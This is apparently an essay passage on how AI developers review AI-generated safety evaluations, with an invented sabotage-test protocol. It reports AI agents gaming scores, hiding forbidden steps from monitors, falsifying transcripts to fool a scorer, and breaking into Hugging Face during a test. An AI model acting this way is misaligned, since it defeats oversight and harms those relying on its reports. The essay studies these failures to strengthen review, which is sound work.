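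Reversing a paper's result and keeping the rest the same would measure the bias directly. Several experiments use nearly the same method but change a different feature of the paper. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) reports that three of four models rated the same economics papers higher when they carried the names of top authors than when they were anonymous. Random names made no detectable difference, so the models were responding to reputation and not just to the presence of a name.

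*Surface or Substance?*, a bachelor's thesis by Al-Amodi (2026), came closer to changing the results. GPT-4o-mini scored abstracts of machine-learning papers from 1 to 100. Removing exact figures and claims about scale lowered the average score by 1.97 points, and adding plausible ones to abstracts that had none raised it by 1.64. Both effects are small, and some of the difference may be reasonable because a precise result is more informative than a vague one. A reviewer can also still tell that a method worked without the figures, for example from the phrase "substantially improves accuracy". The experiment therefore shows that the presentation of results affects scores, but it doesn't test whether the model would score the same study lower if it had found nothing.

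Presentation could still create a rating gap indirectly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found that AI referees penalised cautious writing. Researchers often have to word a null result cautiously, because failing to find an effect does not prove that none exists. The penalty could therefore fall more heavily on null results even if the models did not penalise null results themselves.

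Baumann and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite 60 papers using an AI reviewer's comments. The rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 on average, though they improved only the presentation. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers favoured papers written by AI models and undervalued some work that human experts had valued.

Using several AI reviewers may not remove such preferences. When Baumann and colleagues had AI models review a sample of 60 ICLR papers, the models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Some of the agreement between models may reflect real quality that human reviewers missed, but some probably comes from shared preferences. Three people with different leanings can partly offset one another, but averaging the scores of three models that all prefer positive results reduces random variation without reducing that bias.

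### Telling an AI judge about the consequences

The nearest equivalent to an accountability experiment is *Context Over Content* (2026), which tested AI models that grade other models' responses. The researchers kept 1,520 responses the same and changed one sentence in the judges' instructions about what would follow from the verdict. The judges became more lenient when the sentence mentioned consequences, even when it presented deployment as a reward.

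This sentence raised the stakes without asking the judges to justify anything, and Tetlock had already found that raising the stakes and asking for justification can affect people differently. The experiment does not show what would happen if the instructions told a model that someone would check its reasoning. It does suggest that such a check could miss what influenced a verdict, because the judges changed their verdicts without mentioning the consequences in their written reasoning.

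### Why a prompt that helps with puzzles may leave the rating gap

The rule-discovery results are the best evidence that considering the opposite can help AI models, but a reviewer's task differs from the puzzle in several ways. Jhaveri and colleagues note that their experiment concerns which evidence a model looks for, not how it interprets evidence that someone else has presented. A reviewer usually receives a finished study and cannot propose more numbers to test.

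The model also gets feedback in the puzzle. When it proposes numbers that break its guessed rule and is told that they fit the hidden one, it has proof that the guess is wrong. A model reviewing a study gets no such feedback when it imagines the opposite result. It has to both imagine the study and judge it, and whatever made it favour the original result can influence that judgement. The model also got feedback in the mathematics experiment, because the researchers told it when its answer was wrong.

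The cause of the error may differ too. In the puzzle, models fail partly because they test too few alternatives, and a prompt can make them test more. If an AI reviewer rates positive results higher because its training associated them with good papers, it may consider the alternative and still rate it as less convincing. A prompt to look for weaknesses might then lower its ratings of positive and null results equally, leaving the gap unchanged.

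Researchers can test this more easily with models than with people. A person who reads both versions of a report will notice what was changed, while a model can judge each version in a separate session with no memory of the other. If the gap averages half a point and varies between reports with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 70 different reports would usually be enough to detect it. Running one report 70 times would show only how the model treats that report. To test a prompt, researchers would repeat the procedure with the prompt added and compare the two gaps. They would need to test each model separately, since the dual-goal prompt helped Qwen3-32B when the model reasoned first and harmed it when it answered directly.

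## How AI developers review safety evaluations that AI systems produce

AI developers use models to run and grade some of their safety tests, so any preference an AI reviewer has could affect a decision to release a new model. A company that wants to release a model usually hopes to find that it lacks a dangerous ability or tendency. The companies' publications only partly show how they review such results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each release that describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also plans to publish a more general risk report every three to six months.

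### What AI systems write, run and grade

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and published its test results the same day in a *System Card* (2026). The company's most comprehensive test of whether the model behaves as intended is an automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Reviewers of such an audit presumably work mainly from scores and selected examples. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Claude also did most of the evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

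AI models also review arguments about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of a catastrophe caused by models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, and includes Claude's review of that assessment.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind this figure, called the R&D Automation Index. It is unclear which result the company would prefer, because a high figure is evidence of a capable product but also of a development that its safety policy treats as dangerous.

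Outside investigators rely on AI too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

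The transcripts were not fully reliable either. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Even an unbiased reviewer could therefore misjudge a test result by reading only the record of the test.

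### Research plans frozen before the results

The clearest example of approval before results is an experiment in automated safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

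Before training, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" explaining the method, the reasons for trying it, the data and the training settings. The system froze this text before any results existed and later posted it unchanged beside the score, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons to fit the outcome. One monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code to make sure the agent had not used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. A second monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the mini-paper, or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the run. The scoring program did not score any method that had not passed.

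This resembles Stage 1 of a registered report. Every result also goes to a shared forum, so a failed method stays on record. But the monitors enforce rules about cheating and documentation and, unlike Stage 1 reviewers, don't judge whether a method is worth testing.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, or (raw score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). If the original model behaves well in 40 per cent of cases and the trained model in 85 per cent, the method scores 0.45 / 0.60, or 75 per cent. The system combines three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that scores 90 per cent on two tests and zero on a third gets zero overall, instead of the 60 per cent an arithmetic mean would give. The best methods scored between 26 and 96 per cent, depending on the behaviour.

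A frozen plan does not protect against luck when agents try many methods, and here they tried between 44 and 221 for each behaviour. If 160 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests or hid a forbidden step from the monitors. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

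They also checked the leading methods on a test the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. They used the results to choose which methods to examine further, then ran a separate audit that played no part in the choice. This protects against luck much better than the frozen mini-papers do.

People still wrote the overall conclusions after seeing the results. The title of the paper's other version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, makes a narrower claim.

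The agents' speed makes human review expensive. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, having a person spend an hour reading each of the 1,601 runs would have cost about $240,000.

### Human experts who rejected AI research

Chen and colleagues chose problems where a test score could show whether a fix worked. Many decisions about safety evaluations can't be settled by a score, such as whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended questions of this kind.

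In one test, AI agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the work and rejected both results.

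Two cases are too few to estimate how often such research fails. Even if experts accepted half of all AI-written studies, they would reject both studies in a random pair a quarter of the time. The graders also knew their own answers to the questions and may have been reluctant to accept different ones. But few people were better able to spot a superficial answer, and Kirgis and colleagues consider ordinary peer review overstretched and inconsistent, which is partly why they chose these graders.

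Working code and a complete report are weak evidence that a safety evaluation's conclusion is sound. The engineering will probably pass any check, which gives a reviewer who likes the conclusion an easy reason to check nothing else.

### Thresholds and how companies revise them

Developers set thresholds in advance for the most dangerous abilities. A threshold determines what a finding would mean before anyone has seen it, but reviewers may still choose how to test for the ability and how to interpret an ambiguous score.

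Anthropic distinguishes between models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and models that could help them make new ones (CB-2). In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because the model did not improve on several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

The company had applied these criteria before, so it did not invent them for Opus 5.5. But a search for weaknesses can also be one-sided. Reviewers who respond to a high score by asking what the model still cannot do should respond to a low score by asking what abilities the test missed. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz questions this kind of reasoning about another model, which scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5 on virology. Anthropic still judged it weaker, partly because it checked its own work unproductively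 and misjudged how much a task required. That explanation may be right, but the review was even-handed only if reviewers would have given these faults as much weight had the score been low.

Another threshold concerns the speed of AI research. Anthropic says that its measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Both "sustained" and "attribute" require judgement. Suppose that development is 2.3 times as fast as before, a gain of 1.3 times the original pace. If reviewers credit AI with 70 per cent of the gain, the speed-up attributed to AI is 1.91 times, which is below the threshold. If they credit it with 80 per cent, the speed-up is 2.04 times, which is above it. Reviewers keep this discretion even when the threshold is fixed in advance, unless the company also fixes the method of attribution.

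Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy since the previous report. A company may have a good reason to revise a threshold, such as a definition that was too vague to apply. But if its models are approaching the threshold, it may also be adjusting the rule to fit the results. Readers can tell the difference more easily if the company records which test results it had seen when it made the change.

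A developer can also change the consequences of crossing a threshold. When the third version of its policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That change makes the policy less like a journal's in-principle acceptance of a registered report.

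Tests can also become too easy for a threshold to mean much. According to thezvi, Anthropic could no longer use its usual tests to rule out a higher level of risk from Opus 4.6's research abilities, and relied on a survey of its employees before releasing the model. He thought the release was justified but that the formal procedure was breaking down. Employees' hopes and expectations can influence a survey more than they can influence a test with a fixed pass mark.

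OpenAI's thresholds are part of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the basis for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. There it says that its process covers its released models and, in some cases, models it uses internally. For the internal models, the concern is that they might get around human oversight.

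### Reviewers who know what the company wants

Accountability works best when reviewers do not know which conclusion their audience prefers, but employees of a company preparing a release usually know. In Mowshowitz's account of Opus 4.6, a specialist team evaluated the model, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised its work, and the evaluation then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer before the chief executive made the final decision. This process gives each team a reason to justify its work, but they all work for the company that wants to sell the model. Some of them may prefer caution, so the bias need not always favour release.

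Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need the company's permission to do their work. The terms of three of METR's 2026 assessments were as follows.

| What METR examined | Access | The company's influence on the published text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), June | The final model, a "railfree" version and the models' unedited reasoning | Communications and legal staff had to approve it |
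| The Hugging Face attack (OpenAI), August | Six days on site and over a thousand unredacted transcripts | OpenAI could redact non-public information and suggested other changes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), September | The model, over 10 business days | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final version |

METR (2026) disclosed approval by communications staff at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol post. Such approval makes the evaluator answer to an audience with a strong preference, but it does not prove that the staff changed any finding.

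METR took no payment for its investigation of the attack or its evaluation of Opus 5.5, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the investigation. It also depends on good relations with the companies. METR writes that its investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators admit to such pressure, and the admission is useful because readers could not have detected the pressure from the text.

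The investigation is also evidence that a company may welcome criticism. METR's visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to provide more transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the data. However, OpenAI let METR publish only thirty of the more than one hundred excerpts of the agents' original reasoning in the private report, and required it to paraphrase others. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

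A company's summary can make outside testing sound more conclusive than it was. Anthropic writes that external tests of Opus 5.5 were consistent with its judgement about the pace of AI research. METR (2026) studied whether Claude was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, but says its preliminary evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. The evaluation also did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. The two statements are compatible, but someone who reads only Anthropic's could mistake METR's work for an independent audit of the threshold.

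### Who argues that a reassuring result is wrong

At Anthropic, the Alignment Stress Testing team comes closest to having a duty to argue for the opposite interpretation. Its job was to criticise the evaluation while criticism could still change the decision. An assigned critic is expected to raise objections, whereas a reviewer told to consider the opposite has to look for objections that nobody wants.

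Anthropic has also invited outside criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and received an unredacted version. METR reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the company to update the public report to match the later one. It published its review on 12 March, after the model's release. Criticism published after a release can improve the next assessment but has less influence over the decision to release.

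Anthropic's August *Risk Report* supports its assessment of misalignment with eight claims. Most are reassuring, including the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report also lists four ways the assessment could be wrong. Models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are the right kind of objection because each would make the risk higher than the main argument suggests. They also resemble the weaknesses students in the motorcycle case listed for their own side.

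Claude's review could raise objections that the staff missed. However, a model from the same family as the models being assessed may share their blind spots and may have learned to describe its developer's work favourably. Anthropic could check for this with a reversed-result test.

The monitors in Chen and colleagues' experiment had a narrower task, but they had the advantage of checking the code before a score existed. They therefore could not examine the disappointing methods more closely than the successful ones.

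### Unwelcome results that changed a decision

Companies sometimes act on unwelcome results. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This is good evidence that a test result can outweigh a company's commercial interest, but it does not show that OpenAI scrutinises welcome and unwelcome results equally. A reviewer who demands twice as much evidence for bad news will still accept it when there is enough. OpenAI also made the decision two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when ignoring another warning would have been unusually damaging. A better test would be how the company treats weak or ambiguous warnings when nobody outside the company is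 paying attention.

After disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" on 1 September, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It still released Fable 5.1 the same day. The release is not in itself a sign of bias, since a low risk may be acceptable.

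The incidents also showed that the earlier tests had been too weak. Anthropic later wrote in an analysis that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which shows whether a model will break the rules when it cannot succeed otherwise. The purpose of these tests is close to that of an outcome-neutral check. But Anthropic learned of the gap from incidents rather than from reviewing its earlier reassuring results.

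### What published documents leave out

System cards have a selection problem similar to that of journals, because Anthropic publishes them when it releases a model. If a model does badly enough that the company abandons it, its results may never appear in one, so readers who see only system cards will mostly see models that passed. Risk reports can partly correct this, and the August report has a section on which unreleased models it covers.

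The published documents also report conclusions more fully than the work behind them, and contain little about how long reviewers spent on each result or how often they repeated a test. Such details could matter a great deal. Suppose a test detects a dangerous tendency 80 per cent of the time when the tendency exists. If reviewers accept every reassuring result but repeat every alarming one, and believe an alarm only if it recurs, they will detect the tendency only 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If they require three alarms in a row, the figure falls to 51 per cent. Each repetition would look like ordinary caution in the final report. Chen and colleagues treated a similar practice as cheating when their agents resubmitted the same method to get a better score.

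Published accounts do not appear to describe any developer running a reversed-result test on its own reviewers, human or AI. They also do not appear to describe human reviewers at a developer approving the method of each safety evaluation before its results exist, as referees do for a registered report. Companies may do either without publishing it.

Investigations after an incident could reveal more, because they can compare what reviewers concluded with what later happened. METR's August investigation did not make this comparison, because its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. These would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a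 full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

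## How the three measures could be built into review of AI-generated safety evaluations

A developer could combine results-blind review, considering the opposite and accountability in a single review. The case below is invented, including its threshold and working times, but the calculations hold for any test of the same size.

### An invented sabotage test with no reported cases

A company asks an AI agent to test whether a new model sabotages its users' work, for example by secretly weakening a program it was supposed to repair. The agent writes the tasks and sets up a grader, another AI model that reads each transcript and decides whether it contains sabotage. The agent then runs the new model through 500 episodes, and the grader flags none of them. The company's rules allow it to release the model only if it is 95 per cent confident that the sabotage rate is below 1 per cent.

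An employee who did not work on the test writes sabotage into 20 other transcripts. Two reviewers receive the tasks, the grader's instructions, the 1 per cent threshold and the 20 planted cases with the grader's verdict on each, but not the count from the 500 episodes. If the grader catches fewer than 18 of the planted cases, the agent has to improve it and repeat the check with new ones.

Once both reviewers have approved the test in writing, the company opens the results. Each reviewer records whether they would have accepted the same grader if it had reported 15 cases instead of none. The reviewers then explain their decision to someone outside the team preparing the release.

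### What zero cases in 500 episodes can rule out

If the model sabotages a share *p* of episodes and the grader catches every case, the chance of seeing none in 500 is (1 − *p*)^500. At a rate of 0.1 per cent this chance is 61 per cent, so the test would often miss such a model. At 0.6 per cent it is about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of episodes gives a quick estimate of the rate at which the chance falls to 5 per cent (3/500 = 0.6 per cent). *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies an exact version, the Clopper-Pearson bound, to the failures of AI judges. For zero cases in 500, the bound is 0.597 per cent.

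If the grader catches only 90 per cent of sabotage, the limit rises to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67 per cent. In general, the limit is 3/(*n* × *c*), where *n* is the number of valid episodes and *c* is the share of cases the grader catches. The table shows how much the limit depends on facts that are missing from the headline result of zero.

| Assumption | Valid episodes | Share the grader catches | Highest plausible sabotage rate |
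|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 500 | 100% | 0.60% |
| Grader as good as 18 out of 20 suggests | 500 | 90% | 0.67% |
| Grader that was lucky with the planted cases | 500 | 72% | 0.83% |
| Two fifths of episodes broke down | 300 | 90% | 1.11% |

The third row allows for chance in the planted cases, since a grader that catches only 72 per cent of sabotage would still catch 18 or more out of 20 about one time in twenty. The check is still crude, because a grader that catches 80 per cent would pass it 21 per cent of the time, and one that catches 90 per cent would fail it 32 per cent of the time. More planted cases would reduce both errors.

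The fourth row would block the release. The worry is realistic. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a set of safety tests for AI agents, an AI judge found that about 35 to 49 per cent of tasks failed before the agent could do anything unsafe, typically because the agent got stuck on a website, failed to log in or misused a tool. If that happened in the invented test, the grader could correctly report no sabotage in episodes where the model never had the chance to commit any.

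The formula also assumes the episodes are independent. If the agent wrote only 50 tasks and ran each ten times, and the model always behaved the same way on a given task, the test would contain only 50 separate trials and the limit would be 6 per cent. The limit applies only to situations like those in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that safety arguments often assume a model cannot cause harm with an ability it did not show in evaluations.

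A single confirmed case would raise the limit from 0.67 to about 1.05 per cent, just above the threshold. A reviewer who explained away one alarm could therefore turn a failed evaluation into a pass, so the reviewers should decide what counts as sabotage before they know whether the grader found any.

### Approving the test before seeing the count

If each planted case takes half an hour to write and each reviewer spends half a day on the test, this stage takes 18 hours.

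A reviewer who knows that management wants a release can be biased without seeing the count. A lenient grader can only make a reassuring result more likely, so the reviewer can help the release by approving vague grading instructions. In journal review, by contrast, a reviewer who cannot see the results usually does not know which methods would favour the preferred conclusion.

The planted cases limit this bias if the person who writes them has no stake in the release. Someone who wants the grader to pass could write 20 crude cases in which the model announces what it is doing. A developer could ask an outside evaluator to write the cases, or have one team write them and another try to make them harder to detect. The developer should also plant innocent transcripts that look suspicious, such as one in which the model deletes a file because the user asked it to. Otherwise, a grader that marked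 everything as sabotage would pass the check.

The grader must not be able to tell which cases are planted. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the AI judge's instructions included the expected behaviour for each item, and the judge was one of the three models being evaluated, so it graded its own answers. Its apparent success at spotting the rare cases was also based on only two examples. The researchers later had three judge models, two of which were not being evaluated, grade the same 54 items with and without the expected behaviour. A developer can copy that design with little effort.

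### Faults that only the results reveal

Some faults are very hard to find before there are results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks to see whether their scores changed when a larger program split up or checked their work. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Even so, an error in the code that read the models' answers created a false gap of 48 percentage points on one set of questions, and a missing formatting step made a score appear as zero. Gringras found both faults by reading the raw answers beside their scores.

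The registered plan also had a mistake in one set of questions, which was meant to test whether models tell users what they want to hear but tested factual knowledge about AI instead. Gringras added the right questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison unrelated to safety. A reviewer who read a few of the original questions could have noticed the mistake before any model answered them, which is a reason to show reviewers the tasks themselves and not just a description.

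AI graders can also make mistakes that don't show up in a summary. For *HealthCraft* (2026), a test environment for emergency medicine, researchers regraded stored runs on 44 criteria with a program that checked the log of the model's actions. The program agreed with the AI judge 76.1 per cent of the time. In 73 per cent of the 63 disagreements, the judge had passed the model by citing actions that were not in the log. A sabotage grader could make the same mistake by believing a model's claim that it had run the security checks.

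The company in the invented case therefore needs a way to reopen an approved test. It could release the results in two steps. Reviewers would first see figures that don't directly measure sabotage, such as how many episodes ended early, how many transcripts are empty and how many the grader failed to read. Gringras excluded 625 empty answers, 519 of which had hit a length limit. A poorly written program might count such transcripts as free of sabotage. Reviewers would see the sabotage count only after dealing with these problems.

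Reviewers will still find some faults later, and they will look harder for them if the count is unwelcome. The developer can decide in advance which checks to run whatever the count, and record each change to the test. It can rerun the planted cases after every change and let someone who has not seen the count decide whether a change is justified. Gringras published a log of nine departures or possible departures from the plan, including a configuration error that halved the permitted length of some answers. A log lets an outsider check whether most changes pushed the result in the same direction, though it does not stop reviewers from treating results unequally.

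### An agent that already knows the results

The agent in the invented case wrote and ran the test. If it described the test to the reviewers after running it, it could have shaped the description to fit the result, as researchers can when they write up the methods of a finished study.

Selective reporting of repeated runs is a greater danger. Suppose the model sabotages 0.3 per cent of episodes and the grader catches every case. One run of 500 episodes will show no sabotage 22 per cent of the time. If the agent runs the test five times and submits only the best result, that result will show no sabotage 72 per cent of the time. Reviewers who see only the submitted run, with or without its count, cannot detect this.

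Freezing the plan before the first run, as Chen and colleagues did with their agents' mini-papers, prevents the agent from rewriting it. The company should also count runs using its computing system's records rather than the agent's report, since agents sometimes falsify their transcripts. The agent can still try out the test in advance, but on a different model or on tasks that will not count.

It is safest to finalize the test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, the study publicly registered its data, settings and rules for excluding answers, then waited for new models. Six eligible models appeared, and the study used the first for its main test, so nobody could have tuned the plan to that model's results. An AI company could likewise approve a sabotage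 test before it finishes training the next model, though the new model may have abilities that make the test too easy.

### Proposals to register AI evaluations in advance

Machine-learning researchers have discussed registration for years. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) expressed doubt that they could copy the practice directly from epidemiology, because they develop models by exploring. It suggested regularly releasing new data and changing the test data. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) addressed the same difficulty by proposing that researchers register how they will search for the best settings, since they cannot predict what the search will find. They also recommended registered reports, partly because early feedback is valuable when computing is expensive.

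van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, drew up questions for different kinds of language research and also favoured registered reports. The NeurIPS conference had already hosted a workshop on the idea in 2020 and hosted another in 2021, both of which *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites.

Registration is still not standard practice despite these efforts. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require registration and argues that they should, while acknowledging that it can cause stress and lengthen projects. Gringras calls registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

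Several recent proposals concern evaluations of AI directly:

| Proposal | What evaluators would fix or disclose |
|---|---|
| *PREP-Eval* | Goals, methods and analysis, in a time-stamped registration before data collection; later changes, with reasons |
| *STREAM* | Whether they set score thresholds before the test, and what result would have changed their conclusion |
| *Evaluation Cards* | A public plan that predates the building of the evaluation |
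| Vaccaro's template | Exact prompts, model versions, grader, exclusions and the history of trial runs |

*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an evaluation into six phases and places registration at the end of the third, before the trial runs. Evaluators may still adjust the analysis after a first look at the data, but they have to explain any departure in the final report. Scrutiny can still be unequal, because an evaluator who dislikes what they see in that first look has more reason to adjust the analysis.

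*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover what a company publishes, not how well it ran the test, but some would expose weak review. For example, a report should state whether the company registered its interpretation publicly or with a credible third party, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether reviewers disagreed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes back further, to whether a verifiable plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

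*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment. To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro simulated a test of whether language models are prone to anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported a human-like bias, no bias or the reverse. Someone testing a model for sabotage has similar freedom in choosing tasks and instructions.

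Vaccaro also argues that public registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute, because researchers can more easily keep trying until something works. Researchers could still explore first and then register whatever worked, so the template includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and requires a statement that data collection has not begun. They can lie about this, but lying is riskier if they also have to share their raw outputs and code.

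The template lets researchers change a plan according to rules written in advance. For example, if a pilot shows that a model answers fewer than 20 per cent of questions correctly, the researchers may give it more context. A sabotage test could have a similar rule that if more than a tenth of episodes break down, the researchers repair the tasks and run all 500 again. Reviewers would then have nothing to decide after seeing the count.

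*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) took a stricter approach. It locked its predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and the scripts that judge the answers before collecting data. Its software checked the model version behind each reply and stopped if it was not the exact one chosen. The registered file stays unchanged even when a prediction or pass mark is found to be flawed.

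Registration restrains the people who run a test but not, by itself, the people who review it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that "preregistration" is ambiguous about whether anyone reviews the plan. If nobody reviews it in advance, reviewers first read the plan together with the results and can still be more severe or lenient depending on those results. To reduce unequal scrutiny, a company needs both a frozen plan and reviewers who approve it before they see the results.

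### Asking about 15 cases instead of none

Once the company opens the results, the reviewers in the invented case imagine that the grader had reported 15 cases, or 3 per cent of episodes. They have already approved the grader, so they can easily say they would have accepted that result. It is more useful to ask what they would have done next. Most would have read the 15 transcripts to see whether the grader had misunderstood them. The equivalent check on a result of zero is to read transcripts in which the grader found nothing.

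Reviewers cannot read all 500 episodes, which would take about 83 hours at ten minutes each. A random sample of 60 would take ten hours, plus an hour for the written answers. If the model had sabotaged 15 episodes and the grader had missed them all, the sample would have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one. If the model had sabotaged only five, the chance would be 47 per cent. The sample can therefore expose a grader that is failing badly, but it is weak evidence about rare sabotage. Reviewers also have to recognise the sabotage when they read it.

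Over time, reviewers may give the same stock objection, for example that the model may have recognised the test. The objection could be correct every time even if the reviewers checked nothing. Similarly, *STREAM* avoids vague prompts so that companies can meet the standard only by giving real information. However, it also supplies example answers, and a busy team could copy their form.

A developer can ask reviewers for one objection to each evaluation, along with the transcript or setting it concerns and a check that would settle it. The developer can count how often an objection led someone to run a check, and how often the check changed anything. If a year of objections changed nothing, the tests could be excellent, or reviewers could have stopped thinking carefully. Occasionally adding an evaluation with a known fault to the queue, without telling reviewers, would help to show which.

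Forecasts could make the exercise harder to fake. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes that developers predict a model's results on further tests, and argues that a developer who cannot do this probably cannot predict the model's real-world behaviour either. Reviewers could write down how many cases they expect before the company opens the results. A reviewer who expected ten cases and saw none would have a specific reason to look again, and the company could later check whose forecasts were accurate.

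### Answering to someone outside the release team

Reviewers should answer to someone whose preferred conclusion they don't know, which is hard to arrange in a company with a release date. The head of the product team is a poor choice because that person's preference is easy to guess. A specialist from an unrelated project or an outside evaluator would be better. This person should question the reviewers about their method and have no say in the release. If the two reviewers each spend an hour writing down their reasons and then meet the specialist together for an hour, the process takes five person-hours.

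Managers can't hide that they want to release the model, but they can avoid signalling how much evidence they would accept. The company could also have the specialist question only a random fifth of reviews. Reviewers would still have to prepare for every review, but the specialist would spend much less time than if they questioned all of them.

Combining accountability with early approval has a drawback. Reviewers who have approved a grader in writing have a reason to defend that decision by calling a fault minor when it appears in the results. A third person should therefore decide whether a late fault invalidates the test, and the specialist should praise reviewers for reporting faults in tests they approved.

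In the invented case, the three measures would take about 34 hours of staff time, or $5,100 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. That is a small cost for a test that could block a release, but a company that runs hundreds of automated evaluations could not afford it for each one. It would have to choose in advance which evaluations its release decision depends on, because staff who chose after seeing the results could apply the full procedure only to the unwelcome ones.

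### Whether reassuring results deserve more scrutiny

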